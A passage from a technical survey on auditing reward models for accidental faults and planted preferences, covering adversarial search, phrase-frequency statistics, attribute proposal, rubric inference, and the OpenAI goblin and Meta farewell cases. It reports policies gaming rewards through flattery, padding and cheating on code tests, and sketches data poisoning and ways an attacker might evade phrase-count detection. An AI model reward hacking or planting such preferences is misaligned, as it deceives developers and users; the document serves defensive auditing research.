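which is λb more. With λ at 10, a bonus of one standard deviation is worth ten points to the adversarial policy, compared with one point in ordinary training. If the policy ever writes the brand at all, it should learn to use it heavily, and the auditor would see a series of poor answers that all praise the same company.

If the reference also has a bonus c for the same brand, the gain at the floor shrinks to λ(b − c), which is zero when the two bonuses are equal. For responses well above the floor, mentioning the brand changes the reward by b − λc. When λ is 10, this change is negative if c is more than a tenth of b. A contaminated reference can therefore steer the search away from the planted content, in which case the auditor would have done better to train on the candidate's score alone.

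The 99% success rate doesn't show that the method would catch a planted preference, even though the candidate and the reference in that test had learned from identical data. Accidental errors can depend on the order of the data, so two models trained on the same data often make different ones. But a planted preference is a consistent pattern in the labels, so both models will learn it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge more generally that their method can miss a response that every reward model wrongly scores high.

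The reference should therefore be trained on preference data that a suspected attacker could not have influenced. A second reward model that the auditor downloads may have been trained on the same public dataset as the candidate. A developer with several data suppliers could train a separate reference for each supplier it doubts, leaving out that supplier's data. People or a language-model judge can also act as the reference, but people are far too slow to score every response during training.

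### Searching among responses already known to be bad

An auditor can use a reference scorer to tell a reward model's errors from good answers. The auditor can instead search only for responses that are bad by construction, so that any high score must be a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on the target reward model's score, with no reference and no KL penalty. A fixed table scrambled every token the policy wrote, turning its responses into gibberish, so it couldn't raise its score by writing well. Before training, about 1% of the scrambled responses beat the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. After training, all of them did. A second scrambling method, which used the reward model's vocabulary to decode another model's token IDs, succeeded 97.6% of the time. Against a Qwen-based reward model from the same developer, the two methods succeeded 93% and 98% of the time.

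In Bukharin and colleagues' test, over-training also used only the candidate's score, and it found errors on 8% of prompts. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the reward models differ, but much of the gap is probably due to what the policy was able to write.

The gibberish's score also depended on its length. When Zhang and colleagues cut the responses from the second scrambling method to 1,792 tokens, the responses averaged about 7 points, well below GPT-5's 17.5. At the full 2,048 tokens, they averaged more than 30. An auditor who shortens responses to save money could miss such a fault.

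Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, get readable text without reinforcement learning. Their method, reward-guided decoding, steers a policy while it writes:

1. The policy proposes its five most likely next tokens.
2. The reward model scores the response so far with each of the five added.
3. The method favours the token with the highest value of r(x, response so far + token) + α · log π(token).
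4. The chosen token joins the response, and the process repeats.

Here π(token) is the policy's probability for the token, and α sets how much fluency counts. The expression resembles the one suggested earlier for finding strings that training might reach, but it is applied one token at a time. Step 2 is the weak point because a reward model learns to score complete responses, so its scores for fragments are only a rough guide.

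Pathmanathan and Huang looked for bad responses that the reward model scores highly. They took a policy trained on preference data with the labels swapped, which tended to write responses that people reject, and steered it toward high scores. They also steered a well-behaved policy toward low scores to find good responses that the reward model undervalues.

The experiments used reward models built from Mistral 7B, with 512 examples from each of two safety datasets. The baselines were random edits by a language model and edits aimed at particular attributes of the text. Reward-guided decoding clearly beat both at finding undervalued good responses. On overvalued bad responses, which matter more to an audit, the baselines also worked and reward-guided decoding covered fewer cases. Letting the policy propose ten or more tokens at each step found more errors but made the text less readable.

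One example the method found involves a prompt about stealing personal data. The reward model scored the two answers in the dataset 3.4 and 2.8, but it scored a steered answer full of misspellings 6.0. The misspellings may not be the cause of the higher score, since the content also differed. Pathmanathan and Huang say their method finds examples of failures but not the reasons for them.

After retraining with corrected pairs added, the reward models' accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Both changes are within the margin of error for 512 examples. In the conference version, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) report that robustness to edited responses improved by 35–45% on average.

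Reward-guided decoding requires the policy's token probabilities but only scores from the reward model. Generating a 512-token response takes 2,560 scores. Best-of-n sampling could rank 2,560 responses with the same number of scores, but the policy would have to generate all of them instead of one.

To find a planted brand preference, an auditor would steer the developer's ordinary policy. At some point in the response, the first token of the brand's name would have to be among the policy's five most likely tokens. This requirement is fairly easy to meet, because a response has hundreds of positions, and a well-known brand may well be in the top five after a phrase like "drinks such as", even if the policy seldom picks it. But if the reward model adds no bonus until the whole name has appeared, the search may drop the first token before then.

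### Training a detector against the search

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, replace the reference scorer with a detector that reads the candidate's internal activity. A policy they call the Hacker learns to get high scores from a frozen reward model. At the same time, the detector learns to estimate the probability A that a response earned its score honestly. The Hacker's reward is

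r(x, y) + 0.5 · log A

minus a KL penalty that keeps its text plausible. The logarithm falls steeply as A approaches zero, so the Hacker has to find exploits that the detector doesn't yet recognize. The detector then learns from those.

The detector needs examples of both kinds. For honest responses, Beigi and colleagues used the preferred responses in the preference data, after checking them with a separate measure for each task. They chose the exploits from the Hacker's output by

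(1 − a) · g

where g measures how far the response outscores the preferred one, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. The other factor, a, measures whether the response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does, inside the reward model. A response counts as a likely exploit if it scores very high without moving in that direction.

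The experiments covered three known faults: flattery, excessive length, and code that passes tests by cheating. The detector's average AUC was 0.82. AUC is the chance that it rates a random honest response above a random exploit, and guessing gives 0.5. On 500 honest responses and 500 exploits with similarly high rewards, the reward model's average score was 0.91 for the honest responses and 0.89 for the exploits. The detector's averages were 0.89 and 0.21, and those of GPT-4, which read only the text, were 0.78 and 0.34. The verified exploit yield, a measure of how many of the Hacker's finds were real exploits, was 0.71.

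Beigi and colleagues then trained new policies with the detector reducing the reward of suspicious responses. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Measure | Before training | Ordinary training | Adv-RM | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Response length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 198 | 157 |
| Cheating on code | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 18.4% |

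They attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to its reference, which had the same training-data biases as the candidate. That fits the algebra above. But part of the gap arises because the detector runs throughout training, while Adv-RM repairs the reward model only once. When they used the Hacker's responses for a one-time repair, the policy cheated on 32.3% of coding tasks, which is closer to Adv-RM's rate than to the detector's.

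The results are less encouraging for unknown faults. Detectors trained on flattery recognized exploits based on length, and vice versa, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. When either the training or the test involved cheating on code, the AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.62, not far above guessing. A planted preference for a brand might differ from flattery as much as cheating on code does.

The detector would also learn from the poisoned data. If an attacker added well-written replies that praise a brand to the preferred responses, those replies could pass a quality check. The detector would then treat praise of the brand as a sign of honesty. Beigi and colleagues say their method may not catch faults that come from the preference data itself, and a planted preference is a fault of that kind.

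The method also requires access to the reward model's internal activity, so an outside auditor who receives only scores cannot use it. Training took about 72 hours on eight A40 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours.

### Telling the reward model's faults from the policy's

Content can become more common in a short RL run even if the reward model doesn't favor it. For example, the poisoned Qwen policy of Lai and colleagues developed a brand preference while training on a reward that didn't favor any brand.

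Lai and colleagues also ran a control that shows how to separate the two. They repeated the experiment with insecure code in place of the brand. During reinforcement learning, insecure answers rose from 6% to 72% in a Qwen policy whose earlier training included 300 poisoned examples, and from 4% to 26% in one trained on 80. They stayed at 2% in a policy trained without the poison. The reward and the reinforcement learning data were the same each time, so the difference must have come from the starting policy.

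An auditor can use this design but needs one more run, because a preference planted in the reward model may also stay hidden when the policy is clean. The table shows the expected results of replacing first the policy and then the reward model.

| Source of the content | Suspect policy, suspect reward model | Clean policy, suspect reward model | Suspect policy, clean reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
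| Reward model | Rises | Rises if the policy ever writes it | Stays flat |
| Starting policy | Rises | Stays flat | Rises |
| Both together | Rises | Stays flat or rises slowly | Stays flat |

The last row may describe Baumgärtner and colleagues' attack, in which the same poisoned data reached both the policy and the reward model. An auditor who replaced only the policy would see the brand disappear and might wrongly clear the reward model. *ARES*, by Liang, Ma and colleagues, describes a related problem in safety training, where a language model writes something unsafe and the reward model fails to penalize it. Repairing only one of the two models could hide the fault in the other.

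The paired test takes less compute because its result doesn't depend on what the policy has learned. If the content doesn't raise the score but still becomes more common during training, the source is more likely to be the starting policy than the reward model.

With Adv-RM, the error may also be in the reference reward model. Its errors count λ times as much as the candidate's, so if it unfairly penalizes a brand by d points, the adversarial policy gains λd points for mentioning that brand. The policy would then fill its responses with mentions of the brand even though the candidate neither rewards nor penalizes them. Running the paired test on both reward models would show which one has the error.

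With best-of-n sampling, the auditor can test all four combinations of policy and reward model without any training. The auditor draws one batch from each policy, scores both batches with both reward models, and counts how often the content appears in the top-scoring samples. If the content is too rare to appear in the samples, the auditor has to train a model, and one control run may not be enough because runs can vary. In three repeats of one of Lai and colleagues' experiments on Claude Haiku 4.5, the behaviour began to rise sharply at different times and ended up in 40% to 65% of training responses.

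## Finding what the top-scoring outputs have in common

Whichever optimization method the auditor uses, it usually produces hundreds or thousands of top-scoring responses. A person reading them won't notice that a name appears in 3% of them rather than 0.3%. The auditor can instead count phrases, ask a language model what the responses share, or search for written criteria that reproduce the reward model's choices.

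### Ranking responses within each prompt

A score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt, as Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) point out in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*. If the auditor sorted all the responses by raw score, responses to prompts that get high scores overall would fill the top of the list. For example, if the 32 answers to a question about lighthouses averaged five points more than the rest, all of them could make the list, and the word "lighthouse" would seem to raise the score.

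The auditor can avoid this by ranking responses by their excess over the prompt's own mean:

excess(x, y) = r(x, y) − average score of the starting policy's responses to x

Some prompts also produce a wider spread of scores than others, so it helps to divide the excess by the standard deviation of that prompt's scores. Best-of-n sampling with one winner per prompt already ranks responses within each prompt, but the excess is still useful there because it uses every response in the batch.

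### Which phrases are unusually common

The next step is to count how often each word, phrase and name appears in the top-scoring outputs and in unoptimized responses to the same prompts. Simple ways of ranking words by these counts can be misleading. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, compared the usual measures for finding the words that best separate Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches about abortion. Subtracting one party's rate from the other's put words like "to" and "the" at the top, because the rates of common words vary most by chance. Using a ratio of odds instead gave the highest ranks to obscure words such as "bankruptcy", because a word used only a few times can easily appear in only one party's speeches.

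Their remedy is to divide the log of the odds ratio by its standard error:

δ = log[ (y₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α) ] − log[ (y₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α) ]

z = δ / √( 1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₂ + α) )

Here y₁ is the word's count in the winners and n₁ is the total number of words in them, while y₂ and n₂ are the same figures for the unoptimized responses. The small constant α prevents a count of zero from producing an infinite ratio, and α₀ is α times the number of distinct words. On the Senate speeches, this measure ranked words about babies high for Republicans and words about women high for Democrats, but it still ranked a few words like "the" too high.

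*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) applies this formula to two benchmarks and ranks each word by the lower of its two z-scores, so a word ranks high only if it scores high on both. An auditor could do the same with two halves of the prompt set or two starting policies.

One weakness is that the formula treats every word as an independent draw. *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) uses a collection of 409 British works of fiction to show what can go wrong. Male authors used the name "Matilda" 408 times and female authors 169 times. The chi-squared and log-likelihood tests, two standard tests that count words, put the probability of this gap arising by chance below 1 in 10,000. But all 408 uses came from one book. Tests that count each book as one observation gave probabilities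 between 19% and 78%.

They also split 400 of the texts into two random halves 500 times, so that any difference between the halves was due to chance. The chi-squared test gave unreliable probabilities for 58% of the words, and the log-likelihood test did so for 65%. The three tests that count texts did so for under 5%.

A single response can repeat a brand name twenty times, so an auditor should count how many responses contain the name rather than how many times it appears. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) counts documents this way to find words typical of ChatGPT.

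### A worked example with invented counts

Best-of-n sampling allows a simple test of whether a phrase is related to the score. Suppose an auditor draws 32 responses to each of 500 prompts and keeps the top-scoring response to each prompt as the winner. If the phrase is unrelated to the score, each winner is effectively a random pick from its batch, so if k of the 32 responses contain the phrase, the winner has a k/32 chance of containing it. Adding these chances over all the prompts gives the expected number of winners that contain the phrase.

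A permutation test compares the real result with what random shuffling would produce. *Assessing keyness using permutation tests* (Mildenberger, 2023) proposes such tests for comparing word frequencies because they work with almost any measure of difference and need no assumptions about how words are arranged within documents.

The counts in this table and the brand Zelbrook are invented. The probabilities assume that "in summary" is equally common on every prompt and that no batch contains the other two words more than once.

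| Phrase | Responses with it, of 16,000 | Winners expected, of 500 | Winners observed | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in summary" | 6,240 | 195 | 214 | about 4% |
| "Zelbrook" | 48 | 1.5 | 14 | about 1.5 in 10 billion |
| "pelican" | 2 | 0.06 | 1 | about 6% |

Simple subtraction would rank "in summary" first, because its share among the winners is 3.8 percentage points above expectation, compared with 2.5 for "Zelbrook". Ratios would rank "pelican" first, at 16 times the expected number. Ranking by the probabilities puts "Zelbrook" far ahead of both.

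The auditor also has to allow for the number of phrases tested. If 50,000 phrases are tested at a 5% threshold, up to 2,500 would pass by chance, and "in summary" would pass too. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to one in a million. At that threshold, "Zelbrook" would have passed with as few as 11 winners, while the other two phrases fail.

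The corrected threshold limits how rare a detectable phrase can be. If a phrase appears once in each of k batches, the probability that it wins every time by chance is (1/32)^k, which drops below one in a million only when k is at least 4. So the phrase needs a base rate of about 1 in 4,000 to be expected four times in 16,000 responses, however large its bonus. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the auditor would expect only 1.6 responses containing it. Testing only a list of 500 company names lowers the requirement from four wins to three, so drawing more responses is likely to help more than shortening the list.

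Counting winners also ignores most of the scores. The auditor can instead average the excess of every response that contains the phrase. If there are m such responses and the bonus is b standard deviations, the average will be about b√m standard errors above zero. A name that wins 14 of 48 batches has a bonus of roughly 1.5 standard deviations. With a bonus of that size, the auditor needs about 10 responses containing the name to give it an even chance of passing the corrected threshold, compared with about 30 when counting winners.

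A phrase may pass this test only because it tends to appear alongside something else that the reward model scores highly. Counting winners has the same problem, so a phrase that passes either test still needs the paired test.

Length is the most likely cause of false alarms. If the winners are 50% longer than the other responses, almost every rare phrase will appear in about 50% more of them, even if the phrase has no effect on the score. To correct for this, the auditor can compare the winners with unoptimized responses of similar length, or compare each phrase's increase with the typical increase. Length could not explain a ninefold increase like Zelbrook's.

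If a sentence recurs across the top-scoring outputs, a phrase count will list dozens of overlapping pieces of it, which the auditor should group into one finding. The auditor should also count variants of a name together, such as "Coke" and "Coca-Cola". These counts don't show whether a mention is positive or negative, and the attacks by Baumgärtner and colleagues depended on that difference.

### Asking a language model what the responses share

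Phrase counts will not reveal that the winners contain invented quotations, because every quotation has different words. A language model can describe such a habit. The method that Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy published in February 2026 relies on a language model for the suggestions and on the paired test to check them:

1. The researchers write 20 topics, such as medical advice or dream interpretation, and a language model turns each into a set of user prompts.
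2. Six open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
3. A language model reads several answers to one prompt, sorted by score, and proposes attributes that go with the score. The researchers reversed the scores, so the model was really describing the best-scoring answers while looking for what made answers bad. They also didn't mention reward models, in case it simply listed well-known biases.
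4. After merging similar proposals, the researchers have up to 64 attributes per topic. Each one goes through the paired test, with a single rewriting model to add it and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, to judge which version is better.
5. The 16 attributes that best combine a higher reward with a lower opinion from the judge survive. A language model proposes four variations on each, and the test repeats.
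6. After five rounds of testing, up to ten attributes per topic go through a stricter test with rewriting models from three companies.

The responses in step 2 were ordinary samples. An auditor could add top-scoring ones there and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

The 17 candidates for Skywork-V2-8B, 10 of them later confirmed, came from 7 of the 20 topics. The table shows six of the 17, with one result for each rewriting model.

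| Attribute | Topic | Base rate | Gain in score | Judge preferred it | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | 0.0% | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 2%, 2%, 2% | Yes |
| Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | 1.6% | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 18%, 14%, 8% | Yes |
| Suggests a mental health professional | Conspiracy theories | 6.0% | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 21%, 26%, 17% | Yes |
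| Claims to learn continuously | The model's consciousness | 10.2% | 0.84, 0.95, 0.57 | 12%, 11%, 12% | Yes |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | 0.0% | 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 | 50%, 50%, 50% | No |
| Long bullets in place of short lines | TikTok ideas | 29.7% | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 33%, 18%, 27% | No |

The long bullets show why one rewriting model is not enough. They raised the score by 6.37 points when GPT-5-mini did the rewriting, the largest gain for any of the 17, but by only 0.27 points when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. GPT-5-mini, the only rewriter in the search rounds, had presumably changed something else as well.

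"Hope this helps!" is the most important result for anyone looking for planted preferences. Of the 17 candidates, it has the strongest statistical evidence that the reward model favours it, but it failed the final test because the judge had no preference for or against it. A competent attacker would also plant a preference that doesn't make answers worse, so an auditor concerned about tampering should keep candidates like this one and investigate them separately.

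The judge's judgment is debatable in other cases. In one prompt, the user asked the model to agree that aircraft trails are part of a plot to control the population. The original answer only refused to help, while the rewritten one added that the user might speak to a mental health professional if the subject was causing distress. Many people would prefer the rewritten answer.

### Triple spaces and invented details

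The search that found the triple-space bias started from a spelling mistake in one sampled answer, which led the language model to propose typographical errors as an attribute. These errors lowered the reward model's score by 0.40 on average, and a variation with doubled words lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spacing between words, raised the score by 0.91. That led to triple spaces, which raised it by 0.41 in that round and by more in the final test.

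Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics. The effect ranged from +2.37 points on conspiracy theories to −3.68 on workplace emails, and was positive on 13 topics. The average was only 0.07 points, so an auditor who pooled all the prompts would have found almost no effect.

The finding about quotations reflected a broader problem. In one example, the original answer said it couldn't verify a rumour about a video game, and the rewritten answer added a made-up statement from the studio. The researchers suspected that the reward model favoured invented facts more generally, so they wrote their own attribute for specific false details that were not obviously wrong. Applying it raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the resulting answers only 16% of the time. An auditor should therefore use a proposed attribute as a starting point for further tests,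 since the real fault may be broader than its description.

Most first guesses about what a reward model rewards fail when tested. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, asked GPT-4o to explain why a reward model scored one response in a pair above the other. They then checked whether adding the proposed feature to the lower-scoring response raised its score and whether removing it from the higher-scoring response lowered its score. Across three reward models, only 35–38% of the proposals passed both checks. They also trained smaller models on the results of such checks, and 38–48% of those models' proposals passed.

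### What the search finds and what it misses

Wang and colleagues also tested whether repeated rounds of variation improved the search. They allowed each version of the search 320 attributes in total, spread over five rounds with four variations per survivor, three rounds with eight, or a single round. The five-round search found the strongest and most varied biases, followed by the three-round search and then the single round.

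However, the researchers ran each version only once because of the cost, and only six topics produced any attributes that passed the filters, so the ranking could easily change on a second run. The result is still plausible because variations can reach attributes that no sampled answer contains, as happened with triple spaces.

The researchers added artificial biases to a reward model to learn what the first set of proposals might miss. They chose three features that a program can detect: opening with a word like "Sure", section headers, and lists. A response with the chosen feature received a fixed bonus, and random noise stood in for everything else that affects the score. The researchers then checked whether the language model proposed the rewarded feature.

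It often did so even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. The share of sampled responses that contained the feature mattered far more. The language model did best when many responses had the feature and many did not, and worse when the feature was rare or nearly universal. Each result comes from ten trials, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

A language model that reads the winning responses ten at a time is unlikely to report a rare planted brand. Even if best-of-32 sampling raised the brand's frequency from 1 in 10,000 responses to the maximum possible 0.32%, the brand would appear in only about 3% of the groups, and almost always in a single response. Phrase counts work better here because they add up isolated mentions across thousands of responses.

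Heavy optimization can cause the opposite problem by putting the same content in every output. In Baumgärtner and colleagues' Pfizer case, all the final replies named the company, so a language model reading only those replies would have nothing to compare them with. The sensible remedy is to show it optimized and unoptimized responses to the same prompt together, so that only some contain the planted content.

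How often an attribute appears in the sampled answers limits whether it can be proposed, but not whether it can be tested. Two of the ten confirmed attributes, triple spaces and a short checklist for reporting misconduct, appeared in 0.0% of the sampled answers. The paired test could still measure their effect because the rewriting models added them to the answers. The same method would work for any name on an auditor's list.

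### Written criteria that reproduce the choices

OpenAI has tried to describe a reward model's preferences as a whole. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, present a method called ARGO, which searches for a rubric, a written list of grading criteria. A language-model judge follows the rubric to compare pairs of responses, and the search looks for the rubric that makes the judge agree most closely with the reward model. It minimizes the average of

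KL( reward model's preference, judge's preference given the rubric )

where each preference is a probability that the first response is better than the second. The steps are:

1. A language model writes candidate rubrics.
2. The judge applies each rubric to a set of response pairs and gets a score for its agreement with the reward model.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to write rubrics that score well.
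4. The results of earlier attempts go into the instructions for the next round.

Sodhi and colleagues used ARGO on two reward models, one trained on feedback from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on feedback from experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the first placed concrete results, such as code or lists, above accuracy and described them as "Highly valued even if minor inaccuracies." It also favoured a confident tone and accepting the user's premise. The rubric for the second favoured short, direct answers and penalized invented specifics and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email.

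The two groups also saw different prompts and responses, so their tastes don't explain all of the contrast. Even so, a developer who read the first rubric before training would have had a clear warning about flattery and confident errors. In a separate test on web pages, the rubrics showed that the reward model ranked content and appearance above working features, and it preferred one page with broken buttons.

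For the ordinary users' reward model, the rubrics reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs. Rubrics trained directly on the users' choices reached about 64%, probably because individual choices are noisier than a reward model's scores. Even at 76%, the rubrics mispredict about a quarter of the choices, and some of the agreement comes from the judge, since a capable judge would often agree with a reward model without any rubric. The criteria in a successful rubric are therefore hypotheses, and an auditor should run a paired test on any that look worrying.

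ARGO is poorly suited to finding a planted brand name because it rewards average agreement. If the name decides the outcome in one pair out of 100, adding it to the rubric can improve agreement by at most one percentage point. The search could easily use those words for a criterion that matters more often. Using top-scoring responses in the pairs would make the name more common, and the search more likely to include it. The published version also learns one rubric for a whole domain, which Sodhi and colleagues say can be too coarse, so it would probably miss a preference that applies only to questions about medicines.

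### What each method can express

| | Phrase counts | Proposed attributes | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical finding | "Zelbrook" is nine times as common in the winners as expected | Answers with invented quotations score about 1.2 points higher | Concrete results matter more than accuracy |
| Can describe | Exact words, names and symbols | Any habit a rewriting model can add or remove | Priorities and trade-offs between several qualities |
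| Cannot easily describe | Tone, honesty, or one idea in many wordings | Faults that need a major rewrite, such as weak reasoning throughout | Preferences that affect few pairs |
| Content with a low base rate | Detectable if enough responses contain it | Rarely proposed, but easy to test once someone names it | Unlikely to appear |

Counting phrases is the best way to start searching for a planted entity. It doesn't require a judge, so a well-written mention is as easy to find as a clumsy one, and it takes very little computation once the responses exist. But the counting program has to recognize unusual features. A program that splits text at whitespace and ignores how much there is would miss the triple spaces.

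An attacker could evade detection by phrase counts by planting an attitude instead of a name. If the reward model favours hostility toward a political party, the top-scoring outputs may express it through hundreds of different complaints, none common enough to pass the corrected threshold. A language model that compares these outputs with ordinary answers is more likely to detect the shared attitude, if it appears in a reasonable share of them. The two methods also work well together, because the auditor can give the language model the 50 highest-ranked phrases and ask what they have in common.

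## OpenAI's goblins, a reward fault found after training

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how one reward signal taught the company's deployed models to keep mentioning goblins. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to check for both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

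No single answer looked wrong. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression with only a weak connection to what the conversation needs, so nobody can identify a tic from one short answer.

### How OpenAI found the cause

Creature words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found them concentrated in responses that used ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose this personality, which added instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so they averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest.

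The company then used Codex, its coding agent, to examine responses the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, it compared responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, it tended to score responses containing either word higher.

That percentage is the share of datasets that favoured the creatures, not the size of the bonus. OpenAI calls the rewards "particularly high" but gives no figure, and doesn't say how many datasets it checked. The smallest number of datasets that could produce that percentage is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. If the words made no difference and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of the 21 would favour the creatures a little over 1% of the time.

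The comparison also can't show how much the reward favored the word itself, because responses that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to favor playfulness. A paired test that replaced only the goblin with a plainer metaphor would have measured the bonus for the word itself, but OpenAI reports no such test.

### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only to responses written under the Nerdy instructions. But OpenAI found that during training, the frequency of creature words rose by nearly the same proportion in responses written without those instructions as in responses written with them. The policy had generalized the habit beyond the prompts the reward covered.

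Later training could then reinforce the habit. Developers often use a model's own responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them. Some of the rewarded responses mentioned goblins, so a model trained on them would mention goblins more often, and its responses could become examples for the next round. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The investigation also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

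OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction not to talk about goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the instruction.

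### What a trial run could have shown

OpenAI has published no trial run on the Nerdy reward, so we can only infer what one would have revealed. Some conditions would have helped an audit. The policy already wrote creature metaphors without being asked, and did so across unrelated tasks. The reward also applied to a known set of prompts, so an auditor could have drawn every sample from that set.

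Whether sampling would have been enough depends on how often Nerdy responses mentioned goblins before training and how much a mention raised the score. OpenAI hasn't released either number. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 responses mentioned a goblin, and that a mention added half a standard deviation to the score. With 1,000 prompts and 32 responses to each, about 32 responses would contain a goblin, and each would have about an 8% chance of scoring highest among the 32 responses to its prompt. The auditor would find two or three goblins among the 1,000 top scorers, compared with one by chance, which is too few for anyone reading them to notice.

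Averaging the excess scores of all the responses with a given word would work better, but the auditor would still need about 90 responses with "goblin", which means about 90,000 samples, for an even chance of passing a threshold corrected for testing 50,000 phrases. An auditor who already suspected the word could use the ordinary 5% threshold and would need only about 11,000 samples. Counting all the creature words together would also help, but someone would first have to notice that they were related.

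A small reward bonus for a word can make a model use it noticeably more often after training. At the optimum of the training objective, a bonus equal to β makes a rare word about 2.7 times as common, which is close to the rise in "goblin" after GPT-5.1. If β were a tenth of a standard deviation of the scores, a bonus of that size would be very hard to find by sampling.

A short RL run could also have tested whether the habit spread to other prompts, which best-of-n sampling can't do because it leaves the policy unchanged. An auditor could have trained a copy on the Nerdy reward, sampled it with and without the Nerdy instructions, and counted words in both sets. The two rates moved together closely in the real training, so a long enough trial would probably have shown the spread. It would not have shown the further growth through fine-tuning data, because that happens after the audited run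 ends.

Even then, someone would have had to treat the result as a fault. A playfulness reward that favours goblins appears to work, and a judge asked to pick the more playful answer might well have agreed with it. An audit in 2025 would most likely have missed the goblins or listed them as a harmless quirk. A rule requiring a paired test for any specific noun with an unexplained bonus would have given the auditor a reason to look further.

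### How a planted preference would differ

Nobody deliberately trained the models to mention goblins, but the case shows that a preference for particular words can get through a leading developer's training and persist across several releases. It also suggests that an attacker wouldn't need to tamper with the main reward model, because a minor reward, used for a setting that produced one response in 40, changed how the models wrote in other settings. Developers therefore have reason to audit minor rewards too.

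The way OpenAI found the cause is less reassuring, because it relied on clues that a planted preference might not leave. Employees reported the goblins because they were funny. A brand of running shoe mentioned in an answer about marathon training would attract less attention. The strongest clue was that the goblins were concentrated in one personality, but a preference planted in a reward that covers all prompts would not be concentrated that way. The same-task comparison would still work on a brand name, but only if someone thought to check for that name.

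One accident can't show how often attacks would succeed or how often audits would catch them. People also noticed this one because the habit became conspicuous. An attacker satisfied with a small increase in mentions might never give anyone a reason to investigate.

### Farewells at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta saw a similar habit both in the responses a reward model scored highest and in the policies trained on it (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). They had trained the reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would respond to a message with a heart emoji. Users did this for about 0.1% of messages, often at the end of a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart.

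The reward model was good by the usual measures. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a 0.95 correlation with the change in heart reactions from real users. But the responses it scored highest were often farewells. The paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers noticed this before or after training policies on the reward.

They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama policy, changing only the weight on the heart reward and keeping the weights on the helpfulness and safety rewards fixed. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

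| Weight on heart reward | Responses with "bye" | Change in heart reactions | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72% | – | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | +9.7% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | +28% | 1.28 |

At the highest weight, the policy sometimes said goodbye on every turn, even when the user had typed gibberish. Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes and recorded no visible reward hacking at the middle weight, although "bye" was almost three times as common as at zero weight. A word count on 5,000 responses from each policy would have shown about 100 with "bye" at the middle weight and 36 at zero, a difference far too large to be chance.

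Both policies trained on the heart reward also asked about half as many follow-up questions. An auditor reading the top-scoring responses could easily miss what has disappeared from them, so a phrase count should list phrases that became rarer as well as those that became more common.

Before training, the researchers did make sure that the reward model's scores had little correlation with response length, and the trained policies' responses stayed within 2% of the original length. For farewells, they relied on comparing policies already trained with different reward weights. They recommend such sweeps as an effective way to limit overoptimization, but each policy needed a full training run, which took 256 H100 GPUs one to two days.

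### Faults that appear only in the full training setup

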